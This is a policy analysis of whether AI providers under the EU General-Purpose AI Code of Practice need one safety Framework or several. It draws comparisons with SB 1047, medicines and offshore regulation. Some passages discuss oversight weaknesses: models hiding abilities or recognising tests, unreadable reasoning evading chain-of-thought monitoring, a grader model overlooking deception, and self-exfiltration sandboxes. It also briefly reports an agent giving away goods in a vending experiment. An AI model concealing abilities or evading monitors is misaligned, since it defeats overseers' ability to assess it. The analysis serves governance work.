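The definition of a protocol, however, suggests a company-wide document, because it covers procedures for managing the risks of "covered models" in the plural. Most of the required contents are also general. The developer has to describe its testing procedure, the conditions for a full shutdown, how it will meet its legal duties and how it may modify the protocol. It could reuse much of this from one model to the next. The California State Assembly later summarised the bill as requiring "comprehensive safety and security protocols" from developers, which fits either reading.

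On the most plausible reading, every covered model needed a protocol in force before training, but several models could have shared the same text if it suited each of them. If a company had withdrawn model A in 2027 and model B in 2030, it could have discarded separate protocols in 2032 and 2035 respectively, whereas it would have kept a shared protocol until 2035.

SB 1047 would also have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, even if the same developer had trained the original. Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and a year later trains it further with 5 × 10^25, at a cost of $30 million. The company would have had two covered models under SB 1047 and needed a protocol for the second. It still has one model under the European Commission's lifecycle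 rule. Under SB 53, it probably has to publish a new transparency report but can keep its framework as it is. Because developers now put so much compute into training after the first large run, a strict version of the SB 1047 rule could have led to a new protocol for every major update.

Even so, the results for each model would have fallen outside the protocol, under other duties in the bill, which is reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). Before releasing a model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. From 2026, the developer would have needed a yearly outside audit. While the model remained in use, a senior officer would have had to sign a yearly statement covering the risk that following the protocol might not be enough to prevent critical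 harm from that model.

That last requirement is useful however many protocols a company has. It makes the company check a general procedure against a particular model every year, even if the same text worked for an earlier model. The Code splits this check between the Framework assessment and the reasons for accepting risk in each Model Report.

Because of the veto, nobody knows how companies or courts would have read "separate". The bill shows that lawmakers considered tying a general protocol to the training of each model, but it isn't evidence that this would have worked.

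### High-risk AI systems under the AI Act

The AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems are a closer legal comparison, since they are in the same regulation as the duties behind the Code. They cover systems used for sensitive purposes, such as screening job applicants, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain products. Practical experience with these rules is still some way off, because the Digital Omnibus moved their deadlines to 2027 and 2028 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

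*Article 17*, in the European Commission's online edition of the current AI Act, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a company-wide quality management system. Its written policies and procedures must cover design, testing, data management, incident reporting, record-keeping and the responsibilities of management and staff. They must also include the risk management system under Article 9, a process that runs throughout the life of a high-risk AI system. The Act therefore places risk management, which has to deal with the hazards of particular AI systems, inside a wider set of company procedures.

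Article 17 mixes singular and plural in the same way that makes the Code hard to read. It applies to "providers of high-risk AI systems", but several items concern "the high-risk AI system". Read alone, the singular wording could suggest that each product needs its own quality management system.

Under the EU AI Act, one quality management system can cover many products, even though Article 17 refers to "the" system. A provider applying for outside assessment under *Annex VII* submits "the list of AI systems covered under the same quality management system", along with technical documentation for each of them. This is a good reason not to infer from deadlines in the Code that mention "the model" that each model needs its own framework.

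Under the draft European standard *prEN 18286*, posted on the website of the Greek standards body ELOT, a quality management system can likewise be associated with "one or more AI systems". The wording of Annex VII also does not exclude a provider with two quality management systems and a list of products under each. The Act seems to allow this without expressly saying so, which weakens any argument that a company needs express permission to divide its Framework.

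Technical documentation, by contrast, describes a particular AI system. Under the European Commission's *Annex IV*, it includes the system's intended purpose, its version and relation to previous versions, and how it interacts with other software. The European Commission's *Article 11* has a rule for combining documents when laws overlap. If a medical device contains high-risk AI, its maker writes one set of technical documentation for both the AI Act and the law on medical devices, but a second device would still need its own set.

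Providers can similarly merge their quality management systems across laws, as the Council of the EU (2026) confirmed in the recitals to the Digital Omnibus. Banks and other financial institutions can go further and meet most of Article 17 by following the internal governance rules that already apply to them, except for its requirements on risk management, post-market monitoring and serious incident reporting. A bank's general rules on who is responsible for what can work for AI too, but its existing procedures for detecting and controlling harm may miss harms specific to AI systems.

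A company could have a CV-screening tool and a medical imaging tool under one Article 17 quality management system, although their risks barely overlap, because the system mostly consists of procedures. The Code's Framework contains procedures too, but it also has risk tiers, acceptance criteria and the safeguards needed at each tier. Article 17 therefore strongly supports sharing the procedures across models, but gives less support to sharing the tiers, which have to suit every model they cover.

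High-risk systems also have an intended purpose, so a provider can tell fairly easily which hazards belong to which product. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, and its provider has to consider uses that customers may invent later.

### Medicines and the rule on separate systems

EU medicines law has an explicit rule for dividing the company-wide document. Companies that sell medicines must monitor the safety of their products (pharmacovigilance) and describe their system for doing so in a pharmacovigilance system master file. The European Medicines Agency traces this duty to 2010 EU legislation that aimed to harmonise and strengthen safety monitoring. A risk management plan covers one medicine's known and suspected risks and the measures against them. A company's vaccine and painkiller could therefore share a master file, but each would have its own risk management plan.

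*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 520/2012* (2012), as published on the UK government's legislation site, sets out the details of the pharmacovigilance system master file, which must be accurate and reflect the system in place. Article 1(2) allows a company, "where appropriate", to monitor different categories of medicines through separate systems. The company must write a master file for each system, and together the files must cover every medicine it is authorised to sell.

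The company first decides whether it needs separate systems, and that decision determines the number of files. Suppose one team monitors a company's vaccines with a special database and another monitors its ordinary tablets with different methods. If the company runs these as separate systems, it needs two master files. If one team monitors everything with the same database and methods, two files would wrongly suggest two systems, and the first sentence of the article requires an accurate description.

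The rule is based on categories of medicines, so it doesn't lead to a master file for every product. A category might contain only one medicine, such as a company's only gene therapy, but the company would still need a reason to monitor it through a separate system. The phrase "where appropriate" leaves that judgement partly open, and the article doesn't list acceptable categories.

The requirement to cover every medicine prevents two departments from each assuming that the other is responsible for a product. A provider with several Frameworks would need an equivalent rule to cover every model.

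The Code contains no permission like the one in Article 1(2), but that is weak evidence that it prohibits dividing a Framework, since Annex VII of the AI Act contains no such permission either. The medicines rule is more useful as a model of how to divide a Framework sensibly, and it could provide a test for when to do so.

### Offshore oil and gas

The EU's offshore safety directive, 2013/30/EU, divides duties similarly. A company needs a corporate policy for preventing major accidents and a report on major hazards for each installation. The policy can cover leadership, priorities and the general approach to safety, while the report can cover matters such as the installation's equipment and escape routes.

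A company with two rigs in different waters needs both a hazard report and a company policy. A faulty valve on one rig belongs in a hazard report because it doesn't endanger the other rig, while a decision at headquarters to cut maintenance belongs in the company's policy because it might endanger both. The same division works well for AI, since weak test results concern one model but an understaffed testing team concerns all of a provider's models.

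The idea of an installation is harder to transfer to AI models. A rig is in one place and has an identifiable crew, but a model can run as thousands of copies at once, in products its developer has never seen. A report on a model therefore can't describe its surroundings nearly as fully as a report on a rig can.

### How AI models differ from drugs and rigs

Both older regimes depend on fairly stable categories. A vaccine remains a vaccine after it goes on sale, and a drilling rig remains a drilling rig. But a developer can turn a language model from a chatbot into an agent that writes and runs code by giving it tools, without a new pre-training run. A company with separate Frameworks for chatbots and agents would then have to move the model from one to the other or decide that both applied, which a medicines company rarely has to do with its master files.

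AI models from the same company also share more than most products do. The company may train several models on the same data, distil a small one from a large one and keep all their weights on the same servers. A hidden flaw in the data could then affect every model, and one stolen password might expose all the weights. A contaminated ingredient can also affect several medicines, but two unrelated drugs usually fail for unrelated reasons, which makes it safer to monitor them through separate systems.

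Failure modes are also better known in the older fields. Engineers preparing a hazard report know to consider blowouts, fires and collisions. Toxic doses and allergic reactions are familiar dangers of medicines, and doctors can report unexpected cases. Some of the risks an AI provider has to look for may not yet have occurred anywhere, so it can't simply work through a settled list of hazards for each model. It relies heavily on its general method for finding unfamiliar risks, which belongs in the Framework.

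The biggest difference between drugs and the AI models under the Code's safety chapter is that the models are all general-purpose. A painkiller and a vaccine are for different conditions and different patients, so a drug company has an obvious reason to put them in separate categories. The models all have advanced capabilities, and developers must consider the same four risks for each. A coding model and a chatbot may reach different tiers for cyber offence, but both need a place on that scale. Dividing models by category therefore makes less sense for most AI developers than dividing products does for drug companies, although a developer that runs two different systems for managing risk could have as good a reason as a drug company.

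## What a single Framework saves and what it can miss

A company that could justify either one Framework or several would want to know how much work each option takes and which risks each might leave uncovered. Four responses to the consultations on the Code's drafts deal closely with providers' paperwork, but none discusses this choice. The arguments for each option therefore have to be inferred from comments on related rules.

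### What respondents asked for

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional computing society, responded to both early drafts through its Europe Technology Policy Committee. The committee's *Comments in Response to European Commission Call for Evidence Survey* (2024) contains twelve recommendations on the first draft, none of which mentions the Framework. The closest concerns documentation for companies that build products on a model. The committee suggested templates to reduce the work of registering models, particularly when a developer releases several versions in quick succession.

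The ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee's *Comments in Response to European Commission Call for Evidence Survey* (2025), a reply to the second draft, acknowledges that the drafters had added guidance on a repeatable process for metadata. A process that a company designs once and repeats for each version resembles a company-wide Framework with Model Reports, but the committee didn't extend the idea to risk management.

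Two papers in the German parliament's lobby register are closer to the companies' own concerns. The *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, from a group of unnamed providers, objects to the "scale, cadence, and redundancy" of the reporting duties, especially as more models pass 10^25 FLOP. These providers would presumably dislike writing a Framework for every model, but the paper doesn't say so. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, which is unsigned, proposes that instead of six-monthly assessments, companies report updates to their Frameworks and update a Model Report after a major shift in that model's risk profile. This fits a single Framework with a Model Report for each model, though it doesn't rule out several Frameworks.

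Four papers are a small sample. According to the European Commission's *Second draft general purpose AI code practice published written independent experts* (2024), the chairs received 354 written submissions on the first draft alone. Some other respondents may well have raised the question, and those who found the Framework's scope unclear may have been thinking of it.

### The saving in work

The most obvious argument for a single Framework is that the provider doesn't have to write the same thing twice. A simple calculation, with illustrative numbers and arbitrary units, shows how much this could matter.

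Suppose a company has n models. Writing a Framework takes F units of work, and each model takes another M units. The total work is F + nM with one Framework for the whole company and nF + nM with a separate Framework for each model. A single Framework therefore saves (n − 1)F units, which is a fraction (n − 1)F / [n(F + M)] of the total work with separate Frameworks.

| Models | Framework work (F) | Work per model (M) | One Framework | Separate Frameworks | Saving |
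|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 10 | 10% |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 21 | 25 | 16% |
| 10 | 1 | 4 | 41 | 50 | 18% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 10 | 40% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 9 | 25 | 64% |
| 10 | 4 | 1 | 14 | 50 | 72% |

The saving depends more on the Framework's share of the work than on the number of models. However many models the company has, the saving can't exceed F / (F + M), which is 20% in the first three rows and 80% in the last three.

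If M includes testing the models, it is probably much larger than F. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* included a possible target for the effort spent drawing out a model's full abilities before the most important evaluations. On average, a company would have spent 75% as many engineering hours on this as on its largest internal project outside safety. The final Code has no such target, but it requires a full risk assessment for every model, which is still a lot of work. If M includes that work, even 16% may be too high for five models.

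If M includes only writing the Model Report, the Framework accounts for more of the total. The second draft would have required the Framework to document the company's procedures for 16 commitments, and choosing defensible risk tiers takes a lot of thought even though they fill only a few pages. A single Framework could therefore save a lot of paperwork even though it saves little safety work overall.

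M also falls when models are similar, because a company can reuse evidence and may qualify for the lighter duties on similarly safe models. If M drops from 4 to 2 while F stays at 1, the saving for five models rises from 16% to 27%. A company with many similar models therefore gains the most from a single Framework, and separate Frameworks would also be least informative for such a company.

The formula overstates the saving in one respect, because a sensible company would base its second Framework on its first. Suppose each additional Framework takes a quarter of the work of the first. With five models, F = 1 and M = 4, separate Frameworks then take 22 units of work and a single one takes 21, a saving of less than 5%. With F = 4 and M = 1, the totals are 13 and 9, a saving of 31%. Copying makes separate Frameworks less work, but it also makes them less useful if the company changes little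 more than the model's name, because then nobody has thought much about the additional models.

A company with a separate Framework for each model has to repeat every shared update in each one for as long as the documents exist. Anthropic revised its voluntary policy four times between April and July 2026. If it had kept the same text in five documents, it would have needed 20 edits, each with its own approval and changelog. Someone would eventually miss an edit, leaving the company with two versions of a rule it meant to keep the same.

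Neither lobby paper estimates the burden of compliance in euros or working hours. In the *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, the providers argued that assessments resembling compliance audits would take resources away from reducing risk. Companies have an interest in lighter duties, so this claim deserves some caution without numbers to support it. It is most convincing for pure repetition, where duplicating a procedure takes staff time without making anyone safer.

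### Smaller providers

A small company with one systemic-risk model saves no work by writing a company-wide Framework, since n = 1 and both rules lead to the same document. Its problem is the size of F relative to its staff. Suppose a Framework takes six months of one person's time. That is about 1.7% of a year's work for a company of 30 people and about 0.017% for a company of 3,000. A second Framework would double both figures, but the extra work would be noticeable only at the smaller company.

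In the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs and vice-chairs promised small and medium-sized providers simplified ways of complying where appropriate. They also acknowledged that many risk assessment methods involve significant work and cost, and the draft encouraged signatories to share evaluations and infrastructure.

The second draft had more specific proposals:

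- A larger company would aim to spend 10% of its research hours on exploratory safety research. The target for a small one was zero.
- A larger company would aim to share three new evaluation tools with at least five other organisations each. The target for a small one was again zero.
- Small companies could concentrate on running existing open-source evaluations, while larger ones also had to try to improve on the public methods.
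- A small company could put one named executive in charge of risk management. The indicator for a larger one was a chief risk officer with a well-staffed team.

The Framework remained mandatory despite these changes. Most of the relief concerned research and evaluation, and the simpler rules on responsibilities only made the Framework shorter. The final Code kept those rules but dropped the percentage targets.

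A good template would help a small company more than permission to combine documents it would never have written. METR has released its example Framework into the public domain, so anyone can copy and adapt it. This lowers F, though probably by less than the document's length suggests, because the company still has to justify its own tiers and trigger points, and a copied justification may not be true of its model.

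Separate Frameworks could burden a small provider with two or three models, because the same few people would probably write all the documents, run the evaluations and respond to incidents. A second Framework could take the person who understands the biological tests away from them for a month to format documents, while at a large company it might mean a longer wait for legal review.

### One line of responsibility

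With a single Framework, everyone in the company can find out who makes a decision. For example, an engineer might discover that users can get around a filter protecting three models. If one executive is responsible for all three, the engineer only has to contact that executive. If each model has its own Framework and responsible executive, one executive might withdraw a model while the other two wait for more evidence about the same fault.

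In a company with a dozen models and several research groups, an executive in charge of everything may know little about any particular model. A single Framework can still name a manager for each model, as long as it also makes clear who decides when a problem affects several of them. In the second draft, the drafters wanted companies to allocate responsibility within product and development teams as well as at the top.

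The *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, written by providers, argues that companies should be free to decide how they allocate responsibility internally. If that is right, it is a reason against any strict rule on the number of Frameworks. A company that runs two laboratories with separate management could reasonably say that a single chart of responsibilities would misdescribe its organisation. But the company would still need someone above both laboratories to deal with a fault they share.

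### Security and models in development

Models that share servers need shared security. Suppose a company keeps its flagship and an older, weaker model on the same network, with a demanding security plan for the first and a relaxed one for the second. A thief can enter through the older model's machine and then look for the flagship's weights. Each plan might seem reasonable on its own, and a reader would see the weakness only by comparing both plans with a diagram of the network.

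The second draft called for a register of every device and location where a company stores model weights. Such a register is much more useful if it covers the whole company, because an administrator who finds an unknown copy of some weights may not know at first which model they belong to.

A uniform level of security would be wasteful, however. The unsigned lobby paper *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* calls for security measures that match the risk profile of what they protect. That is sensible, and a single Framework can do it by setting stricter controls for the most capable models. Someone still has to check the whole network to make sure the less protected machines don't offer a way into the others.

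The case for a company-wide Framework is even stronger for models in development. Early on, a company may have only a set of experiments, and it may not know which of them will lead to a large training run or whether it will ever release the result. Much of a Framework written for a single model at that stage would be guesswork, but waiting until the model has taken shape would leave the company without agreed procedures while researchers are already using the model and its abilities may be growing quickly.

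Under the first draft of the Code, signatories would "make updates to the SSF as necessary" before starting a training run for a model with systemic risk (SSF was the drafters' abbreviation for the Framework). Because a company can only update a document it already has, this wording shows that the drafters expected signatories to revise an existing Framework for a new model where necessary. It doesn't prove that they had ruled out several Frameworks.

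A company that preferred separate Frameworks could write a default one to cover every model that doesn't yet have its own, but that default would in effect be a company-wide Framework.

### Common tiers and common mistakes

A company that uses one set of risk tiers for all its models can say which is the most dangerous and whether a replacement for a withdrawn model is safer. In the Code's second draft, the drafters also wanted tiers to be, where possible, on a fixed scale that allowed comparison between signatories. If that was reasonable for rival companies, it is hard to see why one company should use several scales for the same risk.

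A single scale can still treat two models differently. The ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee recommended defining tiers by how often a harm is likely to happen as well as how severe it would be, as is usual in managing operational risk. On such a scale, two models with identical capabilities could be in different tiers because one has a hundred times as many users. The final Code defines its tiers mainly by capabilities, so a company would normally consider the number of users elsewhere in its assessment.

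A mistake in a shared scale can also affect every model that uses it. If a company sets its upper tier for cyber offence too high, all the models it develops may get weaker safeguards than they need. Two teams writing separate Frameworks might have chosen different limits and noticed the disagreement, but within one company the second team would probably start from the first team's text. Comparison with other companies seems a better check, and the Code's second draft included an indicator of whether a Framework was as rigorous, broad and deep as those of providers with similar risks. The providers in the lobby register asked the drafters to remove that indicator.

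### When general wording hides a poor fit

The best argument for separate Frameworks is that a document covering every model can contain little that is specific to any of them. The sentence "We evaluate each model with suitable methods before release" is true of both a chatbot and an agent that runs for days on a customer's computers, but it doesn't help the people testing the agent choose their methods. A Framework for the agent alone would make it harder for the provider to avoid specifying what "suitable" means.

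The Code's drafters had a similar worry about their own rules. In the first draft published by the European Commission, they thought that some types of model, such as those used in agentic systems, might need a new set of detailed measures. The ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee thought the same draft concentrated on language and image models, and wanted it to work for others, such as models for tables and time series. Both comments were about the Code, but if experts doubted that one set of rules would fit every kind of model, a company should have some doubts about whether its single Framework will.

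A single Framework can answer this with a section on agents, but somebody has to notice that the section is missing. Under the second draft of the Code, a company notifying the AI Office of a new model would also have stated whether it considered its current Framework adequate for that model. The final Code doesn't seem to have kept this statement, which is a pity, because it would make a company check each time whether its Framework suits the model, without writing a new document.

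The check would also add little to the total. If it takes 0.1 units for each model, a single Framework for five models takes 21.5 units instead of 21 when F = 1 and M = 4, which is still 14% less than separate Frameworks. The check could become a formality, so the company should have to name the features of the new model that it considered.

### Tests chosen for another model

A related danger is that a company keeps using tests that worked for an earlier model. Suppose it measures harmful manipulation by asking people to read a model's written arguments and recording how much their opinions change. It then releases a model that talks to users in a lifelike voice and remembers earlier conversations. The new model might get the same score on the written test yet be much more persuasive in use.

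The drafters tried to prevent this by tying tests to the model. Under the second draft, evaluations had to match the expected context of use and cover every kind of input and output the model supported. A company that planned to build the model into a product had to test it with similar tools where relevant to the risk. Companies also had to review their evaluations at least every six months and drop those that no longer worked.

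These are general rules that lead to different tests, so one Framework can contain them. A fixed list of tests and cutoff scores causes problems, because a company may stop investigating after a low score. This is most likely with lighter evaluations at trigger points, since companies want them to be quick and automatic. A single Framework should therefore include a rule for choosing tests and require someone to explain why the usual ones suit the model being evaluated.

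Separate Frameworks wouldn't reliably solve the problem. The same evaluation team might put the written persuasion test into all of them, much as Anthropic's misconfigured tests in 2026 affected three models. Exploratory testing, in which people look for abilities that nobody has listed, is more likely to find what both the old tests and the new document left out.

### Whether the Model Report fills the gap

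Defenders of a single Framework can reply that the Model Report already contains the detail. In the *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, providers used a version of this argument against separate assessments of whether companies had followed their Frameworks. They thought reports on individual models should be enough for the AI Office to judge compliance.

The reply is convincing for a released model that the company has tested well, because a separate Framework would add little to the Model Report except another description of the procedure.

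It is less convincing if the procedure was wrong. The company with the voice model could follow its Framework faithfully and report a reassuring score on the written test. The report would be accurate and complete by the company's own standards, and a hurried reader might find nothing wrong. A careful reader might ask why the company hadn't tested speech, but they would have to think of that themselves, since the company didn't.

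An error in the Framework can also make the Model Report less detailed. Under the second draft, a report's level of detail was to be proportionate to the highest risk tier the model had reached or was expected to reach. If unsuitable tests put a model in too low a tier, the company would have to give the AI Office less information than the model's risk warranted.

As a partial remedy, the second draft would have had the company check, six months after a model's release, whether its Model Report contained risks that the Framework had not identified. The company could then use what it learned from one model to improve the rules for the next. The providers wanted to drop this assessment, arguing that the reports made it unnecessary. They were right that it took extra work, but a company can't use a report to correct its Framework unless someone compares the two. The yearly Framework assessment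 in the final Code is an opportunity to make that comparison.

The reply fails altogether for a model that the company uses only internally, because no Model Report is due and the Framework itself has to contain enough detail. A company with an unusual internal model should write down how its procedures apply to that model, whether or not it calls the result a separate Framework.

### What the AI Office can check

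An official investigating one model would probably prefer a document about that model. In a long company-wide Framework, it may be hard to tell which safeguards apply to that model and which were written for others. After an incident, the company could even exploit this vagueness by citing whichever general sentence best fits its defense. A document specific to the model makes it easier to show that the company broke a promise.

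The advantage shrinks once the official looks at more than one model. To check whether a company had corrected a shared fault, the official would have to read all of the company's Frameworks and work out whether differences in wording were deliberate. With ten providers and five models each, the AI Office would have 50 Frameworks to read instead of ten, in addition to the same 50 Model Reports.

A table at the front of a single Framework could give the official most of what a separate document would. It would list every model the company is developing, offering or using, along with each model's tiers, tests, safeguards and any exceptions to the general rules. The company would have to keep the table current. The AI Office could then quickly see if a model was missing or if two very different models had identical entries.

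## Which differences between models would justify a separate Framework

Two very different models can have identical entries in such a table either because the same tests and safeguards suit both or because nobody checked whether they do. To tell these cases apart, a provider and the AI Office need some idea of which differences between models matter.

The Code contains no criteria for dividing a Framework, so those used here are inferred from its other rules and have no official standing. Under these criteria, a difference between two models matters if it makes some part of a shared Framework wrong or useless for one of them. If the same risk tiers, trigger points, tests and safeguards work for both models, a second Framework would only repeat the first, even if the models have very different architectures.

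The definition of similar models in an earlier draft of the Code would be too strict a test for deciding when a model needs a separate Framework. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* required two models to match in architecture, training, data, compute, modalities (the kinds of input and output they handle, such as text or images), capabilities, surrounding software, deployment context and safeguards. They had to match so closely that most AI safety researchers would expect a very similar risk profile. Hardly any two models would meet this definition, and even a chatbot would not match a version of itself with tools, so a provider that wrote a new Framework for every mismatch could end up with more Frameworks than models.

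The Code uses the definition to decide how much testing a model needs, not whether it needs a separate Framework. A provider can test a model in less depth if it already knows how a similar one behaves, while a dissimilar model needs more testing under the same Framework. The list is still a useful reminder of where to look for differences. Most of its items concern how a model operates or what algorithm it uses, and a provider might want to add what the model is for.

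### Differences in operation

An agent with tools can take actions that a chatbot can only describe. Samwald and colleagues list tool use and autonomous operation among the capabilities that can create systemic risk, and they also count access to tools and the level of human oversight as sources of risk. A provider's tests must match the expected conditions of use, including equivalent tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model plan, call tools and keep working). A Framework that relied on written questions and answers to test models would therefore be unsuitable for an agent.

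Some evidence from 2025 suggests that good results with agents don't transfer well from one setting to another. Gardhouse and colleagues describe two experiments in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending machine business. In the first, Claude lost money, partly by selling metal cubes below cost and giving discounts to employees who asked. Months later, Anthropic repeated the experiment with improved models, better oversight tools and a second AI agent acting as chief executive. Results in Anthropic's own offices improved substantially, but the same system then lost more than $1,000 at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

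These are anecdotes about small sums, and nobody designed them as tests of systemic risk. They do show that a good result in one setting can fail to predict how the same system will do in another. A separate Framework for each model wouldn't have helped, because the settings and users differed while the system stayed the same. A rule that agents must be tested in several settings, with users who are trying to exploit them, would have been more useful, and a provider can put that rule in a shared Framework. Gardhouse and colleagues similarly argue that regulation built around separate models or systems will probably miss risks that arise when people use agents in the real world.

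Using more compute at run time is more likely to make a trigger point ineffective. Many recent models work through a problem before answering, and they often do better if they can work for longer. Suppose a provider runs its lighter evaluations whenever training compute doubles, then lets a finished model use 50 times as much compute on each task. Training compute hasn't changed, so the provider doesn't run an evaluation, however much the model has improved.

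The Code already allows trigger points based on run-time compute, and Samwald and colleagues give increased run-time compute as an example of a change that may call for an updated Model Report. They don't estimate how much a model gains from the increase, and the gain probably varies a lot between tasks, so the provider would have to measure it. But the provider can do this by adding one more trigger point, such as a test before every fourfold increase in the compute allowed per task, which hardly requires a separate Framework.

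The choice between hosting a model and publishing its weights affects more of the Framework. A provider that hosts a model can filter requests, check its logs for misuse, restrict access to vetted customers, and switch the model off. It loses nearly all of this control once anyone can download the weights. Users can then train the model to stop refusing requests, and the provider can't recall the copies they have downloaded.

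Several parts of the Framework then need different content:

- The provider needs safeguards that survive in the weights themselves. Measure 5.1 calls for safety mitigations that are robust against attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how the provider releases the model.
- It needs other ways to learn about misuse. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the drafters suggested logging for hosted models, while their suggestions for all models, including open ones, were methods such as anonymous reporting channels and watching software repositories and public forums.
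- It needs a wider safety margin, because it can't reverse the release if its assessment proves too optimistic.
- Its security measures under the Code end for that model once the weights are public, since there is nothing left to steal.

Releasing a model's weights openly doesn't require different risk tiers. A model that can plan a cyberattack has that ability whether people download it or use it through a website, and the provider can set different conditions for hosting and open release at the same tier. METR's example Framework does this for biological risks by ruling out open weights at the dangerous tier. Open release is a good reason to write separate rules on safeguards and monitoring, but it doesn't affect the company's chain of responsibility.

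A model used only by the provider's staff raises other problems. The provider has no customers to vet, but the model may have access to the company's code, its servers and the weights of other models. The Code's security measures for this situation include sandboxes to stop models from copying themselves to outside systems. No Model Report is due for such a model, so the Framework itself has to cover these points.

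Internal models are also a reason to keep a single Framework. Under Measure 7.1, a signatory's Model Report has to describe a model's use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. If an internal model grades the flagship's safety tests and tends to overlook deception, the flagship will look safer than it is. If each model had its own Framework, the rules for the grader and the rules for the tests would be in separate documents, and a reader could easily miss the connection.

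### Differences in algorithm

When a model uses a new architecture or training method, the provider should check whether the change stops something the Framework depends on from working, most likely a trigger point or an evaluation. A new architecture isn't a risk in itself, since it may make a model faster or cheaper without giving it any new dangerous ability.

In distillation, a small model learns from a large one and can acquire much of its ability with relatively little compute, so a trigger point based on the small model's own training compute may come late or not at all. The problem is even clearer when a developer merges the weights of two models, because this produces a new model with almost no training. The second draft suggested assessments at every two- to four-fold increase in effective compute, with longer intervals early in training. Effective compute helps because it accounts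 for better methods, but someone still has to estimate how much a particular method contributes.

A provider can avoid that estimate by adding a trigger point based on results. For example, it might run the lighter evaluations whenever a model's score on a short general test rises by a fixed amount. This works for ordinary training, distillation and merging, so the provider can keep one set of trigger points for all three.

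Unreadable reasoning is harder to deal with. Many current models write out their intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People checking a model can read this for signs that it recognised a test, hid an ability or planned something it shouldn't. Samwald and colleagues rely on these records in several places. They say external evaluators who study a model after release should get its chains of thought, if available. They also list readable reasoning traces that reflect what the model is actually doing among the possible signs of a valid evaluation.

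A model that did most of its reasoning in internal numerical states would leave little written reasoning to inspect. The flagship's tests for loss of control might then be unsuitable for it, because a low score could mean either that the model lacked an ability or that it had concealed it. Safeguards that scan written reasoning for warning signs might be unsuitable too. The Code partly acknowledges this problem in Measure 7.5, which gives reasoning that is less legible to humans as an example of information the AI Office may need to judge whether mitigations work.

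However, that example shows only that the drafters took the possibility seriously, not how often unreadable reasoning has misled evaluators. Legibility may also decline gradually with more training, so that a model's reasoning is readable in March but partly unreadable by September. A provider with a separate Framework for "unreadable" models would have to decide when to move the model across. It seems better to have a common rule that the provider checks whether written reasoning reflects what the model does before relying on it. If it doesn't, the provider uses other evidence, such as the model's internal activity, and leaves a wider margin for error.

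The drafters seem to have expected many evaluations to need rework before another team could run them or they could be used on another model. The second draft set a target for larger companies that 25% of the evaluations in a Model Report should be fully "portable", meaning easy for other researchers to run, partly because they were designed to be independent of any particular model. This is only weak evidence, because the target was a policy goal rather than a measurement and concerned moving tests between teams as well as between models. Still, a provider that assumes all its tests will work for a new model is more optimistic than the drafters seem to have been.

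New modalities can also make a test unsuitable, as with the voice model and the written persuasion test. A provider can widen its Framework to cover them, as the Code's drafters did with their rules. The ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee criticised the first draft of the Code for its focus on language and image models, then welcomed a clear effort in the second draft to extend the guidance to other types of model. It asked only that the main text make this explicit, and didn't ask for a separate code for each type.

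### Why intended use is a weak criterion

A model marketed for coding may also be able to explain chemistry or write political messages. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, compared general-purpose models to car engines in her response to the Code's third draft. Regulators set safety standards for an engine, she argued, rather than certifying every vehicle model built with it. She was distinguishing models from the applications built on them, but her argument also counts against a separate Framework for each intended use. The analogy is imperfect because an agent's behavior may vary more between offices than an engine's does between cars.

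A model's intended purpose is also too easy to declare to justify a separate Framework. If a provider could place a powerful model under a lighter Framework by calling it a customer-service model, many providers would soon understate what their models are for.

Expected use, which signatories must describe in the Model Report under Measure 7.1, is a better basis because the provider can be wrong about it. The provider must also explain its uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into products. Its tests must match the integrations it plans or is considering, as well as those it knows people currently use for similar models, unless it can exclude similar use of its own model. For example, if a provider intends its new model only to complete lines of code but knows that developers already use similar models as autonomous agents, it must also test the model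 as an agent unless it can prevent that use.

Within a Framework, a model's expected use affects which risks the provider adds to the four compulsory ones, which languages and tools it uses in tests, and what it looks for after release. The second draft of the Code allowed a provider to define its tiers partly by the expected scale and type of use, but the final Code allows this only in addition to capabilities. The compulsory risks apply whatever the expected use, so two models with different expected uses still need most of the same assessment.

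A restriction on use deserves more weight once the provider enforces it. Suppose a company offers a biology model to 40 vetted laboratories through its own servers and blocks everyone else. The use is then narrow in practice and not just in intent, and the company can rely on that for as long as the block holds. If a stolen copy would be dangerous, the weights still need the same protection as those of a public model.

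Intended use alone therefore shouldn't justify a separate Framework. Where it matters, the difference will show up in how the model operates.

### A test built from existing rules

A provider can combine the principle with rules from elsewhere in the Code and in EU law. It could ask four questions about the model it wants to treat separately:

1. Does the model make possible a materially different way of causing harm? Appendix 2 uses this comparison to decide whether a model is similarly safe.
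2. Would a Framework assessment find the existing processes adequate for the provider's other models but inadequate for this one?
3. Can a reader understand how the provider manages this model's risks without reading about the other models? This reverses the Code's condition for a joint Model Report.
4. Does the provider really manage the model through a separate system, as a medicines company with a second master file would?

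A new way of causing harm should prompt a closer look, but it doesn't by itself justify a separate Framework. For example, a model with a lifelike voice might make a new kind of telephone fraud possible. If the Framework already requires the provider to look for new scenarios and design tests for them whenever it adds a modality, the process is adequate. Only the results will be new, and they belong in the Model Report.

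If the existing processes are inadequate for the model, the provider has to change them. It could add a trigger point, a new testing method or a different set of safeguards. Most of the differences discussed so far require changes of this kind, and none requires a second Framework.

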